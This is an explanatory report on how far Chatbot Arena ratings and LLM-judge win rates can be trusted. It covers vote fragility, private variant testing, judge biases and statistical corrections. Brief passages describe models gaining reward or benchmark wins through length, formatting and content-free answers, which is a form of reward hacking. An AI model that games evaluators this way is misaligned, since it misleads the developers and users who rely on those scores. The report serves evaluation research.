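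This matters most for models that Arena has retired, because their old votes still affect the ratings but they receive no new ones. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models while the prompts gradually shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. In spring 2025, 205 of Arena's 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site listed only 47 as retired. Weighting the votes can't correct the ratings, because nobody has voted on how the retired models handle today's prompts.

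Finally, a chain of battles must connect all the models. If the models in one group only battled each other, the votes wouldn't show how that group compares with the rest. Singh and colleagues showed in another simulation that missing links can produce wrong ranks. They didn't show that Arena's models had split into unconnected groups, and a split seems unlikely because Arena had about 3 million votes by then.

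### Can two votes change the winner?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings to confirm the result.

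Removing two votes from a dataset of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. The two votes were GPT-4-1106-preview's losses to Vicuna-13B, which ranked 43rd, and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 45th. Losing to a much weaker opponent lowers a rating more than losing to an equal one, because the rating formula assigns that loss a lower probability.

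By a rough calculation, removing two such losses from a model with 3,000 votes raises its rating by less than half a point, while the rating's standard error is about 6 points. The two models' ratings must therefore have been so close that the original data gave almost no reason to prefer one model to the other.

The test also searched for the worst case, and removing two votes at random would almost never have changed which model came first. The result shows that first place meant very little when two models were nearly tied, not that a few votes could have lifted Vicuna-13B from 43rd place to the top. Huang and colleagues ran the same test on 109,892 NBA games and found that removing 17 changed the top team, which doesn't mean that basketball results are arbitrary.

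| Source of results | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-Bench was much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert voters and carefully written questions may explain this. But it also compared only six models, and the researchers found that rankings are harder to overturn when ratings are further apart.

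Ranks based on confidence intervals are less fragile than ranks based on score order alone, but a small change in an interval can still change a rank. In some of the arenas that Huang and colleagues tested, the only model ranked first by this method lost that status after they removed a small share of votes.

The worst case matters more if someone is trying to cause it. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes, added to about 1.7 million real ones, significantly changed the top ranks. Careless voting does less damage per vote, since in another study they cite, replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

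### Private tests before release

Singh and colleagues tried to count the unreleased models that companies were testing on Arena under codenames. They collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity, so this should not have affected the ratings. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon, plus another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for images. The attributions depend on the models' own answers, so a few may be wrong.

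Singh and colleagues describe this as an undisclosed practice that let a few favored companies test many versions and publish only the best score. LMArena rejects this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that it had published a policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also says that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

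The testing program wasn't secret, as LMArena says, but LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every company may test several variants, which suggests that its policy had left this unclear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. The programmer and blogger Willison, who follows the field closely, wrote that the scale of the testing surprised him.

### How much can a company gain by picking the best variant?

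Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. That takes about 1,200 votes per variant, since the standard error in an even contest is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. The ten ratings will still differ by chance. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the company gains about 15 points by luck if it picks the variant with the highest rating.

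More votes reduce this gain. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error falls to 6.3 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants gains only about 14 points. LMArena's simulation of 50 identical submissions gave a gain of about 11 points. The formula that Singh and colleagues use, which tends to overestimate for small numbers of variants, gives 18. The two sides therefore broadly agree on the size of the gain from luck.

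Larger gains require real differences between the variants. The table compares variants with equal true ratings to variants whose true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is 10 points in both cases.

| Variants tested | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if true ratings vary | Part of the latter gain that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 34 | 28 |
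| 27 | 20 | 45 | 36 |
| 50 | 22 | 50 | 40 |

With these numbers, 80% of the gain in the last two columns is real, in the sense that voters do prefer the chosen variant to the company's average one. The calculation is the same as the earlier one for noisy reward scores, with votes in place of a reward model.

Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in their simulation of unequal variants, but they also report a gain of about 50 points for 20. Testing more variants can't produce a smaller gain under the same assumptions, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different setup. Their detailed account of the simulation supports the 50-point figure, and the text of their NeurIPS slides includes neither.

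In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between models. The size of the gain depends almost entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. Arena also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena gives the lower rating as 1054 and points out that the confidence intervals overlap. Overlap alone doesn't prove that the gap is due to chance, but with intervals this wide, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart more than a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that identical models can rank several places apart, but with only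 two copies, it can't show much about the gain from testing dozens.

Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If the versions were equally good, a gap that large would occur only about 3% of the time. Cohere had considered both for release, so using Arena votes to choose between them could have meaningfully changed Cohere's rank.

Luck matters less as new votes arrive after release. If the early votes stay in the rating, a lucky excess of 14 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after 3,000 more. The gain from choosing a variant that voters really prefer doesn't shrink.

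LMArena's defense is therefore convincing for someone who only wants to know how much voters like the released model, but less convincing for someone comparing companies. Suppose two companies' typical versions are equally good, but one company releases its only version and the other releases the best of 27. With the spreads in the table, the second company would have a lasting lead of about 36 points, or a 55% win rate. It may have that lead because it picked the version that best suits Arena's voters, which might not be the best version for other users.

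### Who gets the data, and does it help?

Companies also learn from the prompts their models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined. Singh and colleagues attribute the imbalance to private testing, uneven retirement of models and differences in how often the site shows each model.

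LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the largest companies often have several of those models. It also objected that a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models left out models such as Llama and Gemma, and gave its own figure of 40.9%.

Singh and colleagues report that OpenAI's highest daily sampling rate was 34%, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. The 34% is for GPT-4.5 on February 28, 2025, the day after the date in the model's name, and comes from only 100 sampled battles. It is better evidence that Arena shows new models often than that it always favors OpenAI.

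Access to past prompts could help a developer raise its model's rank because many prompts recur. In nearly 200,000 single-turn conversations with Cohere's models on Arena, about a fifth of the prompts were duplicates or near-duplicates of others from the same month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues measured the benefit by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

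| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show a gain of this size in Arena's human votes. The objection is fair, and the conference abstract specifies that the gain was on ArenaHard.

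It's also unclear how much of the improvement is specific to Arena. Conversations from the site may be better training data for chat than the mix they replaced, and MMLU is a poor test of chat. Comparing the three copies on chat prompts from an unrelated source would have helped settle this. Even so, the experiment makes it likely that a company with plenty of Arena data can tune a model to the site's prompts. Arena still shares such data with developers who test unreleased models.

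### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on the leaderboard, but the public could download only the standard version. After users complained, Meta acknowledged that it had entered a chatbot optimized for the benchmark, The Decoder reported. The standard version performed significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard.

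Arena said it was updating its policies "so this confusion doesn't occur in the future", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on April 8.

The votes correctly showed that people liked the experimental version, which was still ninth by rating in the July 2025 data shown earlier. Its rank misled only people who assumed it applied to the model they could download. Collecting more votes would not have helped them, because the rating was for a different model.

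Under Arena's current policy, a developer who wants a rating published just before release must confirm in writing that the model on the site is identical to the one it will release. The public must get access to the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If Arena finds that the released model is different, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest the model.

### What Arena has changed

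Both sides of the dispute have a commercial interest in it. Cohere, which led the research and employed several of the paper's authors, makes models that compete on the leaderboard. Arena began as a university project whose sponsors included Google, Microsoft and the venture capital firm a16z, and is now a company that sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. These interests matter little for questions that anyone can settle by calculation, such as how much luck contributes, but more for the number of private tests and how often the site shows each model, because only Arena has complete records of these.

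Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. A year later, Arena's policy of April 2026 had adopted parts of two.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, and let nobody withdraw one | Not adopted: developers receive results for unreleased models privately and may withdraw those models |
| Limit the number of private variants per company and publish the limit | Not adopted: every company may test several, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
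| Set clear rules for retiring models, and apply them evenly to open and proprietary ones | Partly adopted: Arena keeps a public list of retired models, but gives only examples of its reasons and has no rule for balance |
| Choose pairs of models to reduce uncertainty as fast as possible | Not adopted: public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with more battles for new and leading ones |
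| Publish all tested models, retirements and sampling rates | Partly adopted: Arena publishes retirements, its ranking code and some of its votes, but no full record of private tests or sampling rates |

Since September 2025, Arena has labeled a model's score "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, and it keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. In its 2025 reply, LMArena proposed a threshold of 2,000 new votes for companies that tested more than ten variants at once. The 2026 policy requires "enough" votes but doesn't give a number.

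The label is a good response to luck, but it doesn't address selection among variants that really differ. Publishing every variant's score would address it, but could discourage companies from testing early versions, which visitors enjoy trying. A reasonable compromise would be to publish how many variants each company tested before a release. Readers could then distinguish a 30-point lead held by the best of 27 versions from one held by the only version tested.

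## How reliable are win rates judged by language models?

Collecting enough Arena votes on a new model takes time, and a developer may want to compare several versions in an afternoon. Many developers therefore use a language model instead of human voters to pick the better response.

The best LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, and they rank clearly different models in roughly the right order. They are less trustworthy when two models are close, or when the judge tends to favor one of them. Errors that affect both models equally only shrink the measured gap between them, which a simple formula can correct. But if the errors favor one model, they can reverse the result, and they can't be detected from the judge's verdicts alone.

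### How MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories, such as writing, math and coding. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. The judge, originally GPT-4, either scores each answer out of 10 or compares two models' answers. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times; otherwise, the result is a tie.

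AlpacaEval uses 805 instructions chosen to represent what people asked in a web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. It compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that it prefers the tested model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The two answers are presented in random order. If they are identical, each gets half a win, according to AlpacaEval's documentation.

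Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by automatically searching for difficult prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how they sorted 200,000 Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of seven qualities each prompt had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and took two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics. The judge writes its own solution before it compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

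| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80 two-part questions | 805 | 500 |
| Opponent | None, or another tested model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) |
| Verdict | Score out of 10, or win, loss or tie | Probability of preferring the tested model | Five-point scale |
| Order of answers | Both | Random | Both |
| Result | Average score or win rate | Average probability | Bradley–Terry fit, reported as a win rate |
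| Cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |

The fixed opponent keeps costs low because testing a new model requires no new comparisons among the old ones. However, the test goes out of date quickly. If two new models each beat the baseline 97% of the time, the test can hardly separate them, even if people would clearly prefer one to the other.

Asking a judge to solve the problem first reduces its grading errors but doesn't eliminate them. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 wrong answers to math questions, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted one as correct. When they told it to work out its own solution before grading, it still failed in 6 trials, often by repeating a mistake from the answer it was grading. It failed in only 3 when they had it solve the problem in a separate conversation and then showed it that solution before it graded.

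### The original agreement figures

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with about 3,000 votes by 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers from six models. When both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, they agreed 85% of the time. Two people agreed 81% of the time.

The formula in the section on human judgments implies that when people agree with each other 81% of the time, the highest accuracy any judge can reach is between 81% and 89%. GPT-4 was therefore already close to the limit on this test in 2023.

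The test was fairly easy, though, because many of the comparisons were lopsided. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the most unevenly matched. A developer comparing two versions of one model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Zheng and colleagues also showed people GPT-4's reasoning when its judgment differed from theirs. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The explanations may have pointed out things people had missed, but they may also simply have been persuasive.

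### Twenty-one judges in 2026

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models made by nine companies. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of answers with expert votes from MT-Bench, 350 pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench. The table shows seven of the judges.

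| Judge | Raw agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Kappa, RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 |
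| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 |

All 21 judges agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges tell good answers from bad ones, because it includes agreement by chance.

Chance explains only part of the gap. If the only labels were "first answer" and "second answer", chance agreement would be 50% and a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues put chance at about a third, because MT-Bench labels can also be ties, but that makes kappa higher:

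$$\frac{0.85-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.70 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}=0.78$$

Neither calculation comes near 0.48, the kappa they associate with 85% agreement. The likely reason is that the two statistics cover different pairs. Raw agreement leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa evidently keeps them. The 2023 figures support this explanation. When Zheng and colleagues included ties, agreement between GPT-4 and people fell from 85% to 66%, which gives

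$$\frac{0.66-0.33}{1-0.33}=0.49$$

RewardBench's labels have no ties, so it provides another check. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6%, which gives a kappa of 0.91 under the two-way formula, compared with the reported 0.898.

For a judge with 85% raw agreement, correcting for chance gives a kappa of 0.70, and including ties lowers it to about 0.48. In the 2023 vote counts, GPT-4 and the human chose opposite answers in only about 10% of all comparisons. In another 24%, one called a tie and the other didn't.

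People do no better by this standard. Two of the 2023 experts agreed 63% of the time on first answers and 67% on follow-ups, with ties included, which gives kappas of 0.44 and 0.51. The low kappas on MT-Bench therefore mostly reflect how many of its pairs are close calls, so they are a poor reason to distrust the judges. Norman and colleagues are still right that an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing its chance level and how ties were treated.

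### Why a judge's rank depends on the test

Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B fell the furthest, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench.

Part of this movement is noise, because the MT-Bench kappas of neighboring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, while each kappa has a standard error of about 0.015. The real error is probably larger, because the 2,391 pairs come from only 80 questions. Llama, in 5th place on MT-Bench, therefore did hardly better than the judge in 15th.

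The differences on JudgeBench, where kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, are far too large to be noise. OpenAI's models improved from 0.309 (GPT-4o) to 0.487 (GPT-4.1) and 0.606 (GPT-5.4). The same three scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. More capable models are much better at recognizing a correct answer, but disagreement among people leaves little room to improve on questions of taste. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning to keep the comparison even, so some of these judges may do better on hard problems in normal use.

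Changing the judge can change a benchmark's results even when the answers stay the same. The correlation between Arena-Hard's and Arena's rankings of 20 models was 0.93 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 0.95 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared ten newer judges and found that a different judge came first on each of three sets of answer pairs. Upgrading from one MiniMax release to the next did not reliably improve accuracy on any of the paper's datasets.

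### Position bias

Early judges had a lot of position bias, meaning they favored an answer because it was shown first or second. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. In 75% of cases, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first.

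Norman and colleagues showed judge models each pair of responses in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for the response shown first was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one position about 69% of the time. Larger and newer models usually had less position bias, but GPT-5.4 (8.3 points) had more than GPT-4o (4.5 points).

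A judge with a low position bias can still change many verdicts when the order of the answers changes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Kimi K2.5 had a position bias of only 0.004, but 9.5% of its verdicts changed with the order, though some of those changes may have come from ordinary variation between runs. Order matters more on hard questions, on average. Across the 17 judges tested for this, the mean share of changed verdicts was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench. The share rose from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 3.8% to 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

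Repeating the same comparison doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency between repeated runs of any judge tested (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but also the worst position bias, so its judgments were reliable but not valid.

Showing every pair in both orders stops position bias from favoring either model, but when position alone decides a pair, it doesn't show which response the judge would prefer without that bias. Each of those pairs gives one win to each model. If they make up 20% of all pairs, a model that would win 60% of the time without position bias gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%.

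### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Norman and colleagues report that verbosity bias has almost disappeared. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict was between 0.0004 and 0.0103.

It is hard to believe that a judge would have no tendency to choose longer answers. Longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for, so even an unbiased judge should choose them somewhat more often. People's votes on MT-Bench also follow visible features of the text. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of those votes from surface form alone, without considering the quality of the answers. Judges that agree with people on about 83% of the same pairs would be expected to show some preference for length, unless the pattern in people's votes comes entirely from other features.

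The correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. Even if a judge ignored length, a correlation calculated on 2,391 pairs would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance. Twenty-one values below 0.011 suggest that something in the calculation cancels the effect. That would happen, for example, if someone combined the two presentation orders and reversed the verdicts but not the length differences. Chen and colleagues accept the figure and argue that the problem is in the labels.

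A better test of length bias changes an answer's length and keeps its content the same. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of each list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler to answers, and on their scale the bias toward padding was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Modern judges seem to have a much smaller bias toward padding than the weaker judges of 2023, but still some. AlpacaEval now has a length-controlled version, which the next section explains.

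### Failures that agreement rates hide

A judge can ignore superficial changes and still miss important ones. Chen and colleagues asked seven judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. They then reworded the claims, either keeping the meaning the same or making the claim stronger or broader in ways that human annotators agreed on. For example, "may improve performance in this basin" could become "improves performance in all basins". At comparable settings, the judges correctly kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They were better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. This is a narrow task, but overconfident wording also misled the human raters described earlier, so a judge may not be a good safeguard against it.

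Averages can also hide a weak category. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of identical answers, where the right verdict is a tie, and pairs in which one answer was known to be better. One judge passed both tests overall on 485 items. But on prompts with precise instructions, it chose the better answer in only 58 of 154 cases when given a strict grading prompt, counting ties as misses.

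The grading prompt greatly affected the judge's accuracy in the main experiment. One Qwen judge chose the better answer 82% of the time with a neutral prompt and 59% with a strict one. Neither prompt led it to prefer one of two identical answers in 102 trials, so a check for invented preferences would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

Researchers have even obtained high win rates on automatic benchmarks with answers that had no useful content, as Usami and colleagues note.

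### Self-preference and preference leakage

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favor its own answers. It is easy to confuse with good judgment, because a strong model's own answer may be the better one. Measuring self-preference requires human votes on the same answers.

Zheng and colleagues compared win rates judged by language models with win rates judged by people. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both models also favored some of their competitors, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers considered the result inconclusive because they had only six models and the differences were small.

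Later evidence also suggests that language models favor answers from their own model family, but the effect appears smaller. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo placed OpenAI's models slightly higher and Anthropic's lower than Arena voters did. Li and colleagues reduced the discrepancy by combining GPT-4 Turbo's judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The reward models discussed in the section on over-optimization also slightly favored answers from their own family.

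Preference leakage is a less obvious form of the problem. Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, and may then use the stronger model, or a related model, as the judge. The trained model has picked up the judge's habits of phrasing and organization, so the judge may favor its answers even though the judge didn't write them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites research that found a systematic bias of this kind. AlpacaEval's leaderboard carries a warning that GPT-4 and Claude may favor models trained on their outputs.

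In 2023, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Its MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10. Training on the full collection, about 77 times as much text, raised the score only to 6.00, but it raised accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU from 37.3% to 47.1%. Most of the initial jump in the MT-Bench score was probably real improvement, since the original LLaMA couldn't hold a conversation, but the experiment can't separate that improvement from any gain due to sounding like ChatGPT, which is in the same model family as the judge.

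To isolate leakage, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with answers from teacher A and the other with answers from teacher B, and then have both teachers compare the copies' outputs. If copy A wins 58% of comparisons when teacher A judges and 46% when teacher B does, the 12-point difference can't come from the quality of the copies, because both teachers judged the same outputs. Human votes on those outputs would then show which judge was more accurate.

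### Correcting a win rate for judge error

Suppose people would prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60% of prompts. The judge agrees with them 85% of the time, whichever model they prefer. It credits A with 85% of the prompts that A should win and with 15% of those that B should win:

$$0.85 \times 0.60 + 0.15 \times 0.40 = 0.57$$

A true win rate of 60% therefore appears as 57%. In general, let *w* be the true win rate, *a* the judge's accuracy when A is better and *b* its accuracy when B is better. The observed win rate *p* and the formula that recovers *w* are

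$$p = a\,w + (1-b)(1-w) \qquad\qquad w = \frac{p-(1-b)}{a+b-1}$$

With *p* = 0.57 and both accuracies at 0.85, this gives 0.42/0.70, or 60%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If a judge is equally accurate whichever model's answer is better, and is right more than half the time, its errors pull every win rate toward 50% but never past it, so the better model stays ahead. Suppose instead that the judge favors A, and is right 90% of the time when A's answer is better but only 80% of the time when B's is. If each model deserves half the wins, the judge's overall accuracy is still 85%, and a developer who checked only that figure would not notice the bias.

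| True win rate of A | Shown by a fair judge | Shown by a judge that favors A | After correction that assumes 85% both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | 48% | 47% |
| 45% | 46.5% | 51.5% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 57% |
| 60% | 57% | 62% | 67% |

The favoritism adds 5 points to A's win rate in every row. The correction then divides by 0.70, which turns those 5 points into about 7. As a result, the corrected estimate is further from the truth than the raw one whenever A's true win rate is at least 50%. In the second row, A appears to be ahead although people prefer B. Judging more prompts would make this wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

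The formula works properly if the developer knows *a* and *b* separately for the two models being compared. Figures from a published benchmark aren't good enough, because they come from other models. If the judge agrees with people only 70% of the time on two closely matched models, a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%. Correcting the result as if the judge's accuracy were 85% raises it to less than 56%.

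### How much a small human-labeled sample helps

A developer can estimate *a* and *b* by having people label some of the same comparisons. With 200 labels and a true win rate of 60%, about 120 labels would be used to estimate *a* and 80 to estimate *b*. Even if the judge's own win rate were known exactly, uncertainty about *a* and *b* would give the corrected win rate a standard error of about 3.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the 200 human votes alone.

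A simpler method makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's win rate on all the prompts and adds the average difference between the human and the judge on the labeled ones. For example, the judge might prefer A 57% of the time across 5,000 prompts. On the 200 labeled prompts, people prefer A 61% of the time and the judge 58%, so the estimate is 57 + 3, or 60%. This method also corrects for favoritism, because the difference includes it. Its standard error is about 2.8 points, the same as roughly 300 human votes would give.

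The judge has therefore saved about 100 human labels, which is useful but far from enough to replace people. Weighting the judge's verdicts optimally would save somewhat more. Feuer and colleagues cite a theoretical limit that such methods can at best halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit matters most for developers of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

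Larger labeled datasets make it possible to correct individual verdicts. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that looks for kinds of answer pairs on which a judge is overconfident or underconfident, then adjusts its confidence to match human choices. Across five datasets, the method typically reduced errors related to position by 64%, to length by 60% and to the judge's own model family by 46%. Accuracy in predicting Arena votes rose from about 63% to 68%.

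The gains depended heavily on the amount of data. The largest remaining position-related error was 3.7% with 53,800 labeled Arena pairs but 13.4% with 709 MT-Bench pairs, where accuracy was also no better than with the best method that used no labels. The correction is also less reliable for rare kinds of prompts, and it reproduces any mistakes in the human labels, including any preference raters have for confident errors.

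Adding more judges improves accuracy less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues polled a small Qwen3 judge repeatedly, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Two judges from different companies can still offset each other's favoritism, as they did on Arena-Hard, even if they add little accuracy.

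### When to use a judge

There are strong practical reasons to use language models as judges. Arena-Hard's 1,000 judgments cost about two cents each, while Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers £0.60 per pair in their experiments. A judge can also grade every checkpoint of a training run on the same prompts by nearly the same standard. The best judges of early 2026 picked the objectively correct answer in JudgeBench about 96% of the time, even without their full reasoning. They would probably catch many errors that a hurried rater would miss.

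Win rates can be reproduced only while the same judge model is available. Companies update or retire their models, sometimes without notice, and scores from a new judge aren't comparable with old ones. AlpacaEval's public leaderboard still uses GPT-4 Turbo and has not changed since December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry from the vendor Klu. Developers who need comparable scores over a long period can use a judge with downloadable weights or save all the answers for regrading.

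Judges are good at rejecting bad versions and finding large improvements. If a new version beats the old one 70% to 30% in both presentation orders, moderate favoritism can't explain the result. But favoritism alone could produce a lead of 53% to 47%, since the judge in the table above would give A a larger lead than that over an equally good model. For such a close result, the developer should use a judge unrelated to either model or to its training data, and have people label a few hundred of the comparisons. If the people and the judge disagree about which version is ahead, the developer should then read the answers on which they differ.

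## How much of a preference score is style?

People and LLM judges both tend to choose longer, better-formatted and friendlier answers, so a model can raise its win rate by changing only how it presents what it knows. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers on AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark. It won 22.9% when told to be as concise as possible.

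Style also affects Arena's human votes enough to reorder models with similar ratings. Statistical corrections can estimate how much of a model's lead is associated with its style, but they can't show whether voters were wrong to reward that style, since a longer answer may be padded or may explain more.

### Why style wins votes

Suppose two models both advise the nervous presenter to do one practice run and choose two points for the audience to remember. One model writes this in two sentences. The other puts each step under a heading, bolds the key words and adds a line of encouragement. The formatting has a real benefit, because a hurried reader can find the main points faster, but it also makes the second answer look more thorough when the advice is the same.

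Style is also easy to learn through RLHF. Detecting a mistake in a legal answer requires some knowledge of law, but a reward model can use length or bullet points as a clue on every topic. A policy can also add a paragraph to any answer more easily than it can learn the facts it lacks, so extra length and formatting are often the easiest way to get a higher reward.

AlpacaEval's early leaderboard showed signs that style affected scores. Its developers had not corrected for length because people, like the automated judge, tended to prefer longer answers, but models then gained higher scores by writing longer answers. In March 2024, a version of Mistral trained with DPO, which generated 16 answers per prompt and kept the best, had a win rate of 34.9%, compared with 29.0% for Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long.

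### AlpacaEval at equal length

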